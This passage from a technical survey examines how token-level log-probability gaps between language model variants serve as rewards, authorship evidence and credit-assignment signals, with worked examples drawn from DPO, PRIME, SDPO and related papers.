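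*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested how much these errors matter by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Subtracting k1 from the reward gives the correct gradient for whole responses, and training was stable. Differentiating k1 directly made Qwen unstable at two of four penalty strengths and Llama at three of four. Using k3 in the reward made training collapse. Differentiating k3, as GRPO does, gives an incorrect gradient, but training was stable. The models trained with correct gradients did better, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data.

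Two papers also keep k3's stable values while correcting its gradient at each position. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses an estimator called k3+, which has the value of k3 but the gradient of k2. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) multiplies k3 by a ratio that equals 1 but has a non-zero gradient, which restores the missing part of k3's gradient. Both corrections assume that the current model wrote the text or, if an older version did, that training adjusts for the difference.

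### The summed gap as evidence of authorship

Suppose a text comes from either P or Q, and one is willing to attribute 1% of Q's texts to P by mistake. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with this error rate correctly identifies more of P's texts than the likelihood-ratio test, which chooses P whenever P(y)/Q(y) exceeds a threshold. The log of this ratio is the summed gap, so the summed signed gap is the best possible statistic for telling which variant wrote a text. (For statistics that only take certain values, exact optimality holds at the error rates that some threshold can achieve.)

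Each token's gap is its contribution to this evidence. Token A doubles the odds in favour of P, and token B multiplies them by 0.57. *TANGO* (2026), a method for watermarking text from one type of language model, similarly detects the watermark by summing each token's contribution to the log-likelihood ratio between the watermarked and unmarked models.

A single token is usually weak evidence of its source. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (Koike, Dugan and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard formula for the lowest possible error rate when both sources are equally likely, (1 − TV)/2. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sources' token probabilities. In the three-token example TV is 0.301, so even the best guess from one token is wrong 35% of the time.

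The evidence grows quickly with length. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* describes a test that adds up the gaps until the total crosses a threshold for P or for Q. If P had written the text and every position were like the three-token example, the paper's formula implies that the test would need about 14 tokens on average for a 5% error rate and 23 for 1%. Real positions differ and depend on one another, but Radvand and colleagues prove that the error rates of their own tests, which average log-probabilities over a text, still fall exponentially with its length.

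In practice, too, signed gaps distinguish text written by different models. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) scored competition mathematics answers from models before and after reinforcement learning. The signed gaps formed two distinct tails, one for tokens the trained model favoured and one for tokens the original favoured. The distributions of KL and entropy, which have no sign, were almost the same whichever model had written the answers.

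Taking absolute values discards this information. If a response has token A at one position and token B at another, its signed gaps sum to 0.13, which is almost no evidence either way, but its absolute gaps sum to 1.26. The lemma therefore doesn't justify Shen and colleagues' use of absolute gaps. The lemma also assumes that the text was sampled from P or Q, which isn't true of responses in a preference dataset.

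### Testing Theorem B.1

Shen and colleagues justify the absolute gap differently. In Theorem B.1, they state that tokens with large gaps are the "primary contributors" to making the helpful and unhelpful variants distinguishable. They conclude that picking these tokens identifies where the two behaviours diverge most, and that the score is therefore more than a heuristic.

Shen and colleagues' proof assumes that both variants give every token a non-zero probability, as softmax does. They correctly write KL(P‖Q) as the sum over all tokens of P(v) × g(v), where P is the helpful variant, and point out that P(v) scales each token's contribution. They then argue that tokens with a ratio far from 1 will dominate the sum because their log-ratios are large, but this doesn't follow, because a large log-ratio can be multiplied by a tiny P(v).

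| Token | Gap | Contribution to KL: P × gap | Contribution using k3: P × k3 | Contribution to TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0.416 | 0.116 | 0.1500 |
| B | −0.56 | −0.224 | 0.077 | 0.1505 |
| C | 4.61 | 0.0046 | 0.0036 | 0.0005 |
| Total | – | 0.196 | 0.196 | 0.301 |

Token C has the largest gap but contributes the least because its probability under P is only 0.1%. It would need a probability of about 9% to contribute as much as A.

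Because B's contribution is negative, it may be unclear what "primary contributor" means. Averaging k3 instead of the gap avoids this problem because it splits the same total into nonnegative parts. Token C then accounts for 2% of the total, compared with 59% for A and 39% for B.

Large negative gaps are an even clearer problem. Suppose LazyBot would write a token half the time and the helpful variant would write it once in a thousand times. The gap is −6.2, and its absolute value makes the token look very important. But the token contributes only −0.006 to KL(P‖Q), compared with 3.1 to KL(Q‖P). The absolute gap is the same in both directions, whereas KL depends on the direction, and the theorem uses only one.

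Shen and colleagues make the argument "more formally" with Pinsker's inequality, which states that TV is at most √(KL/2). The inequality holds in the example, where TV is 0.301 and √(KL/2) is 0.313. However, it compares totals and doesn't show which tokens they come from. TV also depends on differences in probability rather than ratios, so token C contributes even less to it, about 0.2%.

The rest of the proof relies on the claim that tokens with large gaps are "often" those whose probabilities differ most. This empirical claim may be true for some pairs of variants, but the proof gives no evidence for it. The Qwen Pilot Team's results are a reason to doubt it. When they compared models before and after training, the tokens with the largest positive gaps had become much more likely, but were still less likely than other tokens under both models. Prompted variants may behave differently, and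 one can check this by plotting each token's gap against its probability.

If the text were sampled from P, token frequencies would supply the missing weights. In 1,000 tokens from P, token A appears about 600 times and adds 416 to the summed gap, while C appears about once and adds 4.6. But Shen and colleagues score responses that neither variant generated. In 1,000 tokens from D₂, C appears 100 times and adds 461, more than A's 208. C contributes more because it is frequent in D₂, even though it accounts for little of the divergence between P and Q.

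The gap of the actual token can also be small where the variants diverge sharply. Suppose both variants give token X a probability of 50%, but P gives Y 49% and Z 1%, while Q gives Y 1% and Z 49%. The KL at this position is 1.87, nearly ten times that of the running example, but if the actual token is X, the gap is zero. Computing the full KL at each position is a better way to find where two variants diverge. The same two forward passes already provide the necessary probabilities, so the extra requirement is mostly memory.

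A narrower version of the theorem does hold. A token with a large gap is strong evidence about which of the two variants would have written it, however rarely the token appears. But the gap measures a token's value only if the variants are linked to success, for example if Q became P through training on a reward.

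## When a trained model's gap from its starting point is a reward

The argument for treating the gap as a reward is strongest when the gap is between a trained model and its own starting point. If training maximises a reward while penalising drift from the starting model, and succeeds completely, the gap summed over a response's tokens equals the reward, apart from a scale factor and a constant. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used this result to derive DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

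### The best trade-off between reward and drift

Let Q be the starting model, P the model in training and r(x, y) the reward for response y to prompt x. Training looks for the P that maximises

average of r(x, y) over responses from P − β × KL(P‖Q),

where β sets the price of drift. The solution is

P*(y | x) = Q(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over Q's responses to the prompt, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. We can check the solution by rearranging it to r = β log(P*/Q) + β log Z(x) and substituting this for r in the objective. The log Q terms cancel, leaving β log Z(x) − β KL(P‖P*). Only the second term depends on P, and it is largest when P equals P*, where the KL divergence is zero.

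Taking logs of the solution gives the reward reading of the gap:

β × log [P*(y | x) / Q(y | x)] = r(x, y) − β log Z(x).

The constant β log Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt but differs between prompts. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.5. A correct response then has a scaled gap (β times the gap) of 0.21 on a problem that Q solves 60% of the time, and 0.75 on one that Q solves 10% of the time. Gaps can therefore rank responses to the same prompt, but comparing them across prompts mixes reward with prompt difficulty.

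DPO avoids the constant by using only comparisons. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response y₁ to y₂ is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Since both responses answer the same prompt, β log Z(x) cancels, and DPO can train P directly by minimising

−log σ(β × gap of the preferred response − β × gap of the rejected response).

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that this restriction loses no generality. Any reward in the Bradley–Terry model equals the scaled gap of some P plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term changes neither the preferences nor the best model.

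### From responses to tokens

DPO's derivation treats a response as a single choice. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, redo it for a model that chooses one token at a time and may receive a reward at any of them. If s′ is the text after adding token v to s, then at the optimum

β × g(v | s) = r(s, v) + V(s′) − V(s).

V(s) is the "soft" value of the rewards still to come. If the only reward comes at the end of the response, V(s) is β times the log of the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways Q might finish the response from s. Before the last token, the scaled gap is then the change in V, so the token gap is an advantage. A token that receives no reward itself can have a large gap because it makes a high reward later more likely.

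This advantage differs from the ordinary one because the exponential gives more weight to the best outcomes. Suppose β is 0.1, one token always leads to a reward of 0.5, and another leads to a reward of 1 in 40% of cases and 0 otherwise. The second token has the lower expected reward, 0.4, but its soft value is 0.91, so it gets the larger gap. If β is large compared with the differences in reward, the exponential is nearly a straight line and the scaled gap approaches the starting model's ordinary advantage.

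Because the gap is an advantage, it can't show where in the response the reward arrived. Suppose one scheme gives 1 at the end of a correct solution and 0 at the end of a wrong one. Another gives 0.5 once the model has set up the problem, then adds 0.5 if the answer is right or subtracts 0.5 if it is wrong. The totals are the same, so both schemes lead to the same optimal model and the same gaps at every token. This is an example of potential-based shaping, in which a function Φ assigns a number to each partial text and the reward for a token changes from r(s, v) to r(s, v) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a whole response, the added terms cancel except for the values of Φ at the start and end. Those values are the same for every response to the prompt if Φ is zero once a response is complete. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that such changes leave the optimal behaviour unchanged. Rafailov and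 colleagues prove that they also leave the predicted preferences unchanged.

### Two models trained on opposite rewards

The same formula applies to a pair trained in opposite directions. Train one copy of Q on r and another on −r, both to the optimum. Their log-probabilities differ from log Q by r/β and −r/β, apart from constants, so

β × log [P⁺(y | x) / P⁻(y | x)] = 2r(x, y) − a constant for the prompt.

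For example, suppose Q starts a solution with algebra half the time and with geometry the other half. Algebra leads to a right answer 90% of the time and geometry 30% of the time. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.5.

| Response | Reward | Under Q | Trained on reward | Trained on its negative | β × gap between trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, right | 1 | 45% | 68.8% | 12.7% | 0.85 |
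| Algebra, wrong | 0 | 5% | 1.0% | 10.4% | −1.15 |
| Geometry, right | 1 | 15% | 22.9% | 4.2% | 0.85 |
| Geometry, wrong | 0 | 35% | 7.2% | 72.7% | −1.15 |

Right and wrong responses differ by exactly 2, twice the difference in reward, whichever method the response uses. At single tokens the factor of two breaks down:

| Token | Ordinary advantage under Q | β × gap, trained on reward vs Q | Twice that | β × gap between trained models |
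|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Geometry | −0.30 | −0.25 | −0.51 | −0.47 |
| Right, after algebra | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Wrong, after algebra | −0.90 | −0.95 | −1.91 | −1.71 |
| Right, after geometry | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 1.31 |
| Wrong, after geometry | −0.30 | −0.54 | −1.07 | −0.69 |

For "algebra", the opposed pair gives 0.55 rather than 0.33. Choosing algebra raises the success rate from 60% to 90%, a factor of 1.5, and cuts the failure rate from 40% to 10%, a factor of 4. The first model's gap mostly reflects the change in successes, while the gap of the second model, which was rewarded for failing, is more sensitive to the change in failures. The two soft values are therefore not negatives of each other, even though the rewards are.

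Every gap in the table has the same sign as the token's ordinary advantage under Q. This always holds when the reward is 0 or 1, because the first model's soft value rises and the second's falls whenever Q's chance of success rises. It can fail with graded rewards, such as when the choice is between a certain reward of 0.5 and a 40% chance of 1. Liu and colleagues' DPO-trained models are a real example of a pair trained on opposite rewards, since swapping the preference labels under Bradley–Terry is the same as reversing the sign of the reward.

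### What the result assumes

Any two models satisfy these formulas for some reward. If we define r as β times the gap between any P and Q, then P is the optimal model for that r. This holds even for a model prompted to be helpful and the same model prompted to be LazyBot, so the formula provides no evidence that Shen and colleagues' gap measures helpfulness. The formula is informative only when the reward P was trained on came from something outside the two models, such as human preferences or an answer checker.

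Even then, training has to reach the optimum. Real training stops after a limited number of steps, so the gap may be largest on whatever the model learned fastest. Training without a KL penalty has no such optimum, because β is zero and the formula for P* divides by β.

The model whose log-likelihood is subtracted must be the one used in the penalty. If it is some other model Q′, the scaled gap contains an extra term, β log(Q/Q′), that is unrelated to the reward. For example, comparing a preference-trained model with the raw base model, instead of the instruction-tuned model it started from, counts everything that instruction tuning changed as reward.

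Finally, the scored text should resemble the training text. DPO fixes the difference in gap between paired responses in its dataset but leaves much else about the gap unconstrained. Even within the dataset, a good response can have a negative gap. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts. When they fine-tuned it on the preferred summaries before applying DPO, DPO lowered the average gap of both the preferred and the rejected summaries while widening the margin between them. This fall is expected, because the average gap on the starting model's own text is −KL(Q‖P), which cannot be positive.

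Their evidence that DPO assigns credit to the right tokens is an illustrative example, not a measurement. They took a correct summary of a job offer, which gave the salary as $38,000 and the position as entry-level, and changed these details to $250,000 and a management position. When they coloured each token by its gap, the false details stood out and the other tokens barely changed. They also tried beam search, which looks for the most probable text by keeping several candidates at once. With five candidates, it raised the model's win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points. With more, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which they interpret as a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward.

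### Step rewards from answer labels

If the gap is an advantage, a model trained only on whether final answers are right should be able to score individual steps. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. A process reward model scores each step of a solution and normally needs a label for every step. Math-Shepherd, a common method, gets these labels by having a model finish the solution several times from each step. Yuan and colleagues instead trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, using only the correctness of the final answers. The training objective rewarded a high sum of scaled gaps for correct solutions and a low sum for incorrect ones. The researchers then used the gaps within a solution as step scores, which makes the trained model an implicit process reward model.

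They support this with a proof that the sum of the scaled gaps up to a step equals an average of the final reward over Q's ways of continuing. This is the exponential average described above, though they call it an exact expectation. With a reward of 0 or 1 and β = 0.05, the value they use, a partial solution that succeeds 10% of the time would have a soft value of 0.88, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would have 0.99. The reward their model learns isn't confined to 0 and 1, so the actual values may be more or less compressed than this. More importantly, the "final reward" in the proof is itself the summed gap, and the equality holds for any two models, trained or not. Only experiments can show whether the gap tracks correctness.

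Three models wrote 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. For each set, the method scored every step and picked the solution whose worst step had the highest score.

| How the solution was picked | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One solution, no choice | 39.1% |
| Log-probability under the untrained Llama model | 45.8% |
| Math-Shepherd, retrained on the same problems | 47.8% |
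| Gap, trained on single right and wrong solutions | 48.4% |
| Best ready-made process reward models | 49.1% |
| Gap, trained with DPO on pairs of solutions | 50.4% |

The DPO-trained gap did best, and the version trained on single solutions needed about 39 times less computation to develop than Math-Shepherd. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels didn't help (50.1%). These results are good evidence that training on answers can produce a useful score, but weaker evidence for using the gap specifically. The untrained model's log-probability provided more than half of the improvement over not choosing among solutions, and when Yuan and colleagues stopped subtracting the starting model's log-probability at scoring time, accuracy hardly changed. Picking the best whole solution also doesn't test whether the score finds the step that went wrong.

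Another result conflicts with the idea that the trained model is optimal for correctness, since such a model should solve more problems than its starting point. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 45.2% of the problems before DPO training as a scorer, but only 25.8% after. The only variant that improved as a solver, trained with a method called KTO, was the worst scorer. If the gap ranked every correct response above every incorrect one, training must have moved probability from incorrect to correct responses overall. The fall in accuracy suggests that the ranking fails on much of the text the trained model writes, even though it works on solutions from other models.

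Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, used the same score in a training method called PRIME. It keeps a model in training, a separate reward model and a fixed reference model, all starting from the same weights. In each round, the model in training writes several solutions to each problem, a checker marks the answers, and PRIME updates the reward model on these marks. Each token's reward is β times the gap between the reward model and the reference. PRIME adds up these rewards from each token to the end of the response and combines the total with the outcome reward.

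At the optimum, the scaled gaps from a token to the end add up to the final reward minus V(s), the soft value just before the token. This difference compares the actual result with what could have been expected at that point, so it is a noisy estimate of an advantage. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRIME was 2.5 times as sample-efficient as training on outcomes alone and improved performance on difficult mathematics by 6.9%. Cui and colleagues found that updating the reward model during training was essential. With a fixed reward model, the text being scored would drift further and further from the data that model was trained on.

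### Sensitivity to wording

Implicit reward models use the summed gap as the reward. The usual alternative is an explicit reward model, which adds a small output layer to a language model and computes a single score from its hidden representation, the numbers that encode the text. Earlier work had found that implicit reward models tend to rank new responses less accurately. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two types using the same starting models, data and loss.

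Razin and colleagues show that an implicit model can learn to recognise correct responses without learning to write them. They therefore reject the explanation that it has a harder job than an explicit model because training it means raising the probability of good responses. They prove that the gap can separate all correct responses from all incorrect ones while the total probability of a correct response rises by no more than a constant factor, so a probability that was negligible at the start can remain negligible. They also trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit model identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but could not produce a single correct route.

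Razin and colleagues' own explanation is that the gap depends on the particular tokens in a response. Suppose the training data rank "Yes" above "No", and the test is whether the model ranks "Sure" above "Nope". Assume for simplicity that the hidden representations stay fixed. DPO's loss then raises the raw score of "Yes" and lowers that of "No", but doesn't change those of "Sure" and "Nope". Softmax shifts the log-probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" by the same amount, so their gaps are equal and the model can do no better than chance at ranking them. An explicit reward model learns a direction in the hidden representation. If "Sure" lies close to "Yes" in that representation, it gets a higher score even though it never appeared in training. Razin and colleagues prove this for one-token responses. For longer responses, their analysis shows that raising the reward of one response can even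 lower that of a paraphrase, because raising the probability of one token leaves less for others that fit the same place.

An experiment tested the prediction on prompts asking whether the model agrees with a statement, using four handwritten responses that agree and four that disagree. Across four small models, both types of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models had reversed the preference.

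The result was less extreme on ordinary datasets. Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a collection of chat preferences, or on RewardMATH, which pairs correct and incorrect solutions. The table shows the share of new pairs ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test responses | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
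| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics in other wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models did worse when the wording changed but the task stayed the same, and about 10 points better when models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code. The theory explains the first result but not the second. The experiments tested only scores for whole responses. Token rewards come from the same log-probabilities, so they are probably also sensitive to wording, but the accuracy figures don't measure how much.

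### Changing what training asks of the gap

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, tested scores for individual steps. They accept that implicit reward models can rely on superficial features, but attribute this to the training target rather than the gap itself. Training on outcomes constrains only the sum of the token gaps. If a correct solution of 100 tokens needs a total scaled gap of 2, the model can put all of it on the opening phrase or 0.02 on each token, and the loss on that solution is the same. If the model were exactly optimal on every possible response, only one division would be correct, but training on a finite set of solutions allows many.

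The alternative, IPVRM, averages the scaled gaps up to each token and trains each average to predict the final outcome. That outcome shows how one continuation from that point turned out, not whether each step was correct. Over many solutions, the model can learn which beginnings tend to succeed.

To test step scores, they used ProcessBench, where the task is to locate the error in a solution. Results are reported as F1, which balances finding errors against raising false alarms. The solutions are in a different format from the training data, so the test also measures sensitivity to format. They then used the scores in reinforcement learning and measured average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems. Q-RM in the table is an explicit reward model.

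| Starting model | F1: implicit, outcome-trained | F1: Q-RM | F1: IPVRM | Accuracy: GRPO | Accuracy: PRIME | Accuracy: GRPO with IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 38.2 | 39.1 | 14.5% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.3 | 45.6 | 33.5% | 34.4% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 27.3 | 34.0 | 4.2% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 37.7 | 38.3 | 9.8% | 9.2% | 9.9% |

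The outcome-trained scores were much worse than IPVRM's at locating errors on three of the four models. They were nearly as good at picking the best of several whole solutions in the format they had trained on. This is what one would expect if training had determined the total score for a solution but not how that total was divided among its tokens. PRIME's advantage over GRPO was also much less clear than in its original paper. It gained less than a point on the Qwen models and lost less than a point on the Llama models. IPVRM improved on GRPO on every model, though by only 0.1 points on Llama-3.2-3B.

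IPVRM still computes its token scores from log-probability ratios, so its results count against the view that the gap is unsuitable in principle as a reward. They also weaken the claim that training on answer labels automatically produces step rewards, since the same labels gave better step scores when they were applied to every partial solution during training. Gao and colleagues describe the token scores as a local training signal rather than exact advantages, and they keep the checker's outcome reward alongside them.

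Other methods score units larger than tokens. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adds up the gap over each action an agent takes and uses the model from before the latest update as the reference. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) scores whole turns of a conversation, on the grounds that dividing one outcome among many tokens gives a noisy signal. *rePIRL* (2026) instead changes the loss. It treats PRIME's objective as a simplified version of its own that omits the weights correcting for differences between the model that wrote the responses and the model that training is meant to describe. Its process rewards count for only 5% or 10% as much as the outcome reward.

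## When conditioning on the outcome makes the gap a measure of success

A trained model's gap from its starting point equals a reward only if training reached its optimum. A gap can also measure success without that condition. Suppose one variant gives the model's token probabilities in attempts that go on to succeed, and the other gives them in attempts that go on to fail. By Bayes' rule, the gap at a token is then the change in the log-odds of success once that token is added. In practice, researchers approximate the two distributions with prompts, so the gap measures this change only as accurately as the prompts reproduce those distributions.

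### Bayes' rule

Let Pr(success | s) be the chance that a model reaches the right answer if it continues as usual from the partial response s, and let Pr(success | s, v) be the chance if it writes token v next. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, Pr(success | s, v) is the action value of v.

Suppose the chance of success from s is 0.4 and rises to 0.7 if the model writes v, which it does 20% of the time. Of 1,000 attempts from s, 400 succeed and 600 fail. The model writes v in 200 attempts, of which 140 succeed and 60 fail. Token v therefore appears in 35% of the successes (140 of 400) and 10% of the failures (60 of 600).

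Bayes' rule gives the same numbers:

Pr(v | s, success) = Pr(v | s) × Pr(success | s, v) / Pr(success | s),

and likewise for failure. Dividing the success equation by the failure equation cancels Pr(v | s), and taking logs leaves

log [Pr(v | s, success) / Pr(v | s, failure)] = logit Pr(success | s, v) − logit Pr(success | s),

where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) is the log-odds. In the example, the gap is ln(0.35/0.10) = ln 3.5 = 1.25. The log-odds of success rise from −0.41 to 0.85, which is also 1.25. The one-sided gap compares successes with all attempts and equals ln(0.35/0.20) = ln 1.75 = 0.56. This is the change in the log-probability of success, ln(0.7/0.4).

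The token's own probability cancels, so its rarity does not by itself affect the gap. With these two variants, a gap of 4.61 would mean that writing the token multiplies the odds of success by 100.

Both gaps rise with the action value, so they rank the candidate tokens at a position correctly. *TreeHCA* (2026), a method for training agents, relies on this ranking, but only for binary rewards and choices made at the same point. The sizes of the gaps are less reliable. The table shows five candidate tokens at a position where Pr(success | s) is 0.4.

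| Chance of success after the token | Advantage | One-sided gap | Two-sided gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.39 | −3.69 | −4.19 |
| 0.10 | −0.30 | −1.39 | −1.79 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 3.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 5.00 |

The last two tokens differ by 0.04 in advantage but by 1.65 in two-sided gap. The one-sided gap compresses differences among good tokens and exaggerates those among bad ones. Comparisons between positions are also misleading, because raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% gives almost the same two-sided gap as raising it from 50% to 67%. But if the success probability is known, the advantage is exactly Pr(success | s) × (e^g − 1), where g is the one-sided gap. In the example, this is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30.

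### Learning from past attempts

In *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) developed this idea for reinforcement learning in general. They use "hindsight probability" to mean the probability of an action given what happened later. If the action made no difference to the outcome, its hindsight probability equals its original probability.

They use the ratio of the two probabilities to rewrite the advantage. After an attempt that took action v, the credit for v is

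(1 − original probability / hindsight probability) × final reward.

In the example, v receives a credit of 1 − 0.20/0.35 = 0.43 after a success and 0 after a failure. Since 70% of attempts with v succeed, its average credit is 0.30, which equals its advantage. Another version of the method weights rewards by the hindsight ratio, so an attempt can also provide information about actions it didn't take.

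Harutyunyan and colleagues estimate hindsight probabilities by training a model on the agent's own attempts. Given a situation and the eventual outcome, the model predicts which action the agent took. They showed that this works on small diagnostic tasks, but a language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens at each position and rarely reaches the same partial response twice.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this training by putting the successful final state in the prompt and computing the probability of each of the agent's earlier actions. It then divides each of these hindsight scores by their average over the whole attempt, instead of by the action's original probability. *RELACE* (2026) points out that an action may score highly in hindsight because it was already plausible. Suppose one action has a probability of 0.9 with or without the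 outcome in the prompt, and adding the outcome raises another's from 0.1 to 0.3. Dividing by the original probabilities gives 1 and 3, but dividing by the average hindsight score, 0.6, gives 1.5 and 0.5, which reverses the ranking. *RELACE* therefore scores each action both with and without the outcome.

*GraphHCA* (2026) uses no hindsight prompts. When an action always leads to the same next state, the one-sided ratio is the success probability of the next state divided by that of the current one. The method pools many attempts into a graph, estimates each state's success probability, and uses the change in the logarithm of that probability as credit. This measures outcomes directly, but it needs attempts that pass through the same states.

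### Feedback in the prompt

Most methods for language models use a prompt instead. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), in which the model first answers a question normally. A second prompt then combines the question with a correct solution from another attempt, if there is one, and any feedback on a failed attempt, such as an error message. The same model scores its original answer under this prompt, and the one-sided gap for each token becomes that token's advantage. Formally, SDPO minimises the KL divergence from the model's ordinary predictions to its predictions with feedback, usually over the 100 most likely tokens at each position.

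In one example, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes a range that ends at n + 1. The feedback is "Don't include n." The gap is then negative where the range ends and close to zero almost everywhere else, so it locates the mistake even though the prompt contains no corrected code.

SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 131 recent LiveCodeBench programming problems to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. The feedback helps even without credit for individual tokens. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the advantages over each response, so that every token received the same score, SDPO still beat GRPO, though by less than with separate token scores. The method also depends on how well the model can use feedback. It improved only slightly on GRPO with the smallest Qwen3 models and did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge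 that SDPO's advantages are biased estimates of what would increase expected reward.

### Posterior compatibility

SDPO's context is usually a solution or an error message rather than the bare fact of success. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, work out what the one-sided gap measures in this more general case. If z is the feedback and x the question, then under an assumption they call posterior compatibility,

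g(v | s) = log Pr(z | x, s, v) − log Pr(z | x, s).

The gap is therefore the change in how predictable the feedback is once the token is known. Adding up these changes over a response y cancels everything except the start and the end:

sum of the gaps = log [Pr(z | x, y) / Pr(z | x)].

This is the pointwise mutual information between the response and the feedback, which measures how much more likely the feedback becomes once the response is known. If the response makes the feedback four times as likely, the gaps sum to ln 4 = 1.39. If z is "success", the formula gives the change in the log-probability of success, which was 0.56 in the earlier example.

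Posterior compatibility means that the model's predictions with and without feedback come from the same joint distribution, which can be pictured as a table of how often each response occurs with each piece of feedback. The prediction without feedback uses the whole table, and the prediction with feedback uses only the rows with that feedback. The prediction without feedback must therefore equal the average of the predictions under each possible feedback, weighted by how often that feedback occurs. The earlier example meets this condition because 40% of attempts succeed and 60% fail, and 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.20.

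A prompted model need not satisfy this condition. Suppose a model normally writes "Wait" with probability 0.20, but becomes more assertive after seeing any solution and writes it with probability 0.05 after a correct one and 0.04 after an incorrect one. If these are the only two possible contexts, the condition requires 0.20 to be a weighted average of 0.05 and 0.04, which is impossible. The one-sided gap of −1.39 reflects only the change in style, although it would mean that "Wait" cuts the chance of success by three quarters if the condition held. The two-sided gap is only 0.22, but it equals a change in the log-odds of success only if the two contexts truly represent success and failure.

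Conditioning on a prompt that contains the correct answer also differs from conditioning on the model finding that answer. A model that sees the answer may skip steps it would need to find the answer itself, and the gap then penalises those steps. Nguyen and colleagues point out that texts labelled "helpful" and "unhelpful" need not correspond to success and failure under any single distribution. The identity therefore doesn't apply to *LLMdoctor*'s helpful and LazyBot prompts, which describe two personas rather than two outcomes.

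Shen, Huang and colleagues tested one consequence of posterior compatibility on two models, using 100 multiple-choice materials science questions for each. They forced the model to answer immediately and recorded the probabilities of A, B, C and D. They repeated this four times, each time with a hint that a different letter was correct, and checked whether some weighted average of the four hinted predictions matched the prediction without a hint. Such an average matched to within 0.001 on all 100 questions for Qwen3-8B and on 80 for OLMo-3-7B.

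This test is easy to pass because four predictions that each put nearly all the probability on a different letter can be averaged to match almost any distribution over the letters. With Qwen3-8B, a hint typically raised the suggested letter's probability to at least 98%, so the result mainly shows that the model follows hints.

Shen, Huang and colleagues don't count OLMo's failures against the assumption, because OLMo often ignored the hint on those questions. But if adding the hint had changed nothing, the predictions would have matched exactly and OLMo would have passed. The added text must have shifted its answers in some other way, and the hinted predictions were biased towards D. The researchers acknowledge that the test covers only four letters at the final answer, so it can't confirm the assumption across the whole vocabulary or in the middle of a response, where token credit is most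 needed.

Even if the assumption holds, a token that predicts the feedback may not predict success. Shen, Huang and colleagues prove that the gap ranks tokens by their effect on success if the feedback meets two further conditions. It must be more likely after success than after failure, and once the outcome is known, it must not depend on which token the model wrote. A checker's "correct" meets both conditions. A correct answer taken from the dataset fails the first, because it is the same whether the model succeeds or fails. An error message that names a line fails the second, because it depends on the code as well as on whether the code failed. None of the feedback in their main experiments is a bare "correct" or "incorrect", so the exact result doesn't apply to those experiments.

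### Informative but generic tokens

A token can also make the feedback more predictable without helping to solve the problem. Shen, Huang and colleagues found that, in a response to a programming problem about binary strings, "import" and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" had gaps about as large as the choice of algorithm did. Such text fits almost any programming question followed by feedback about code.

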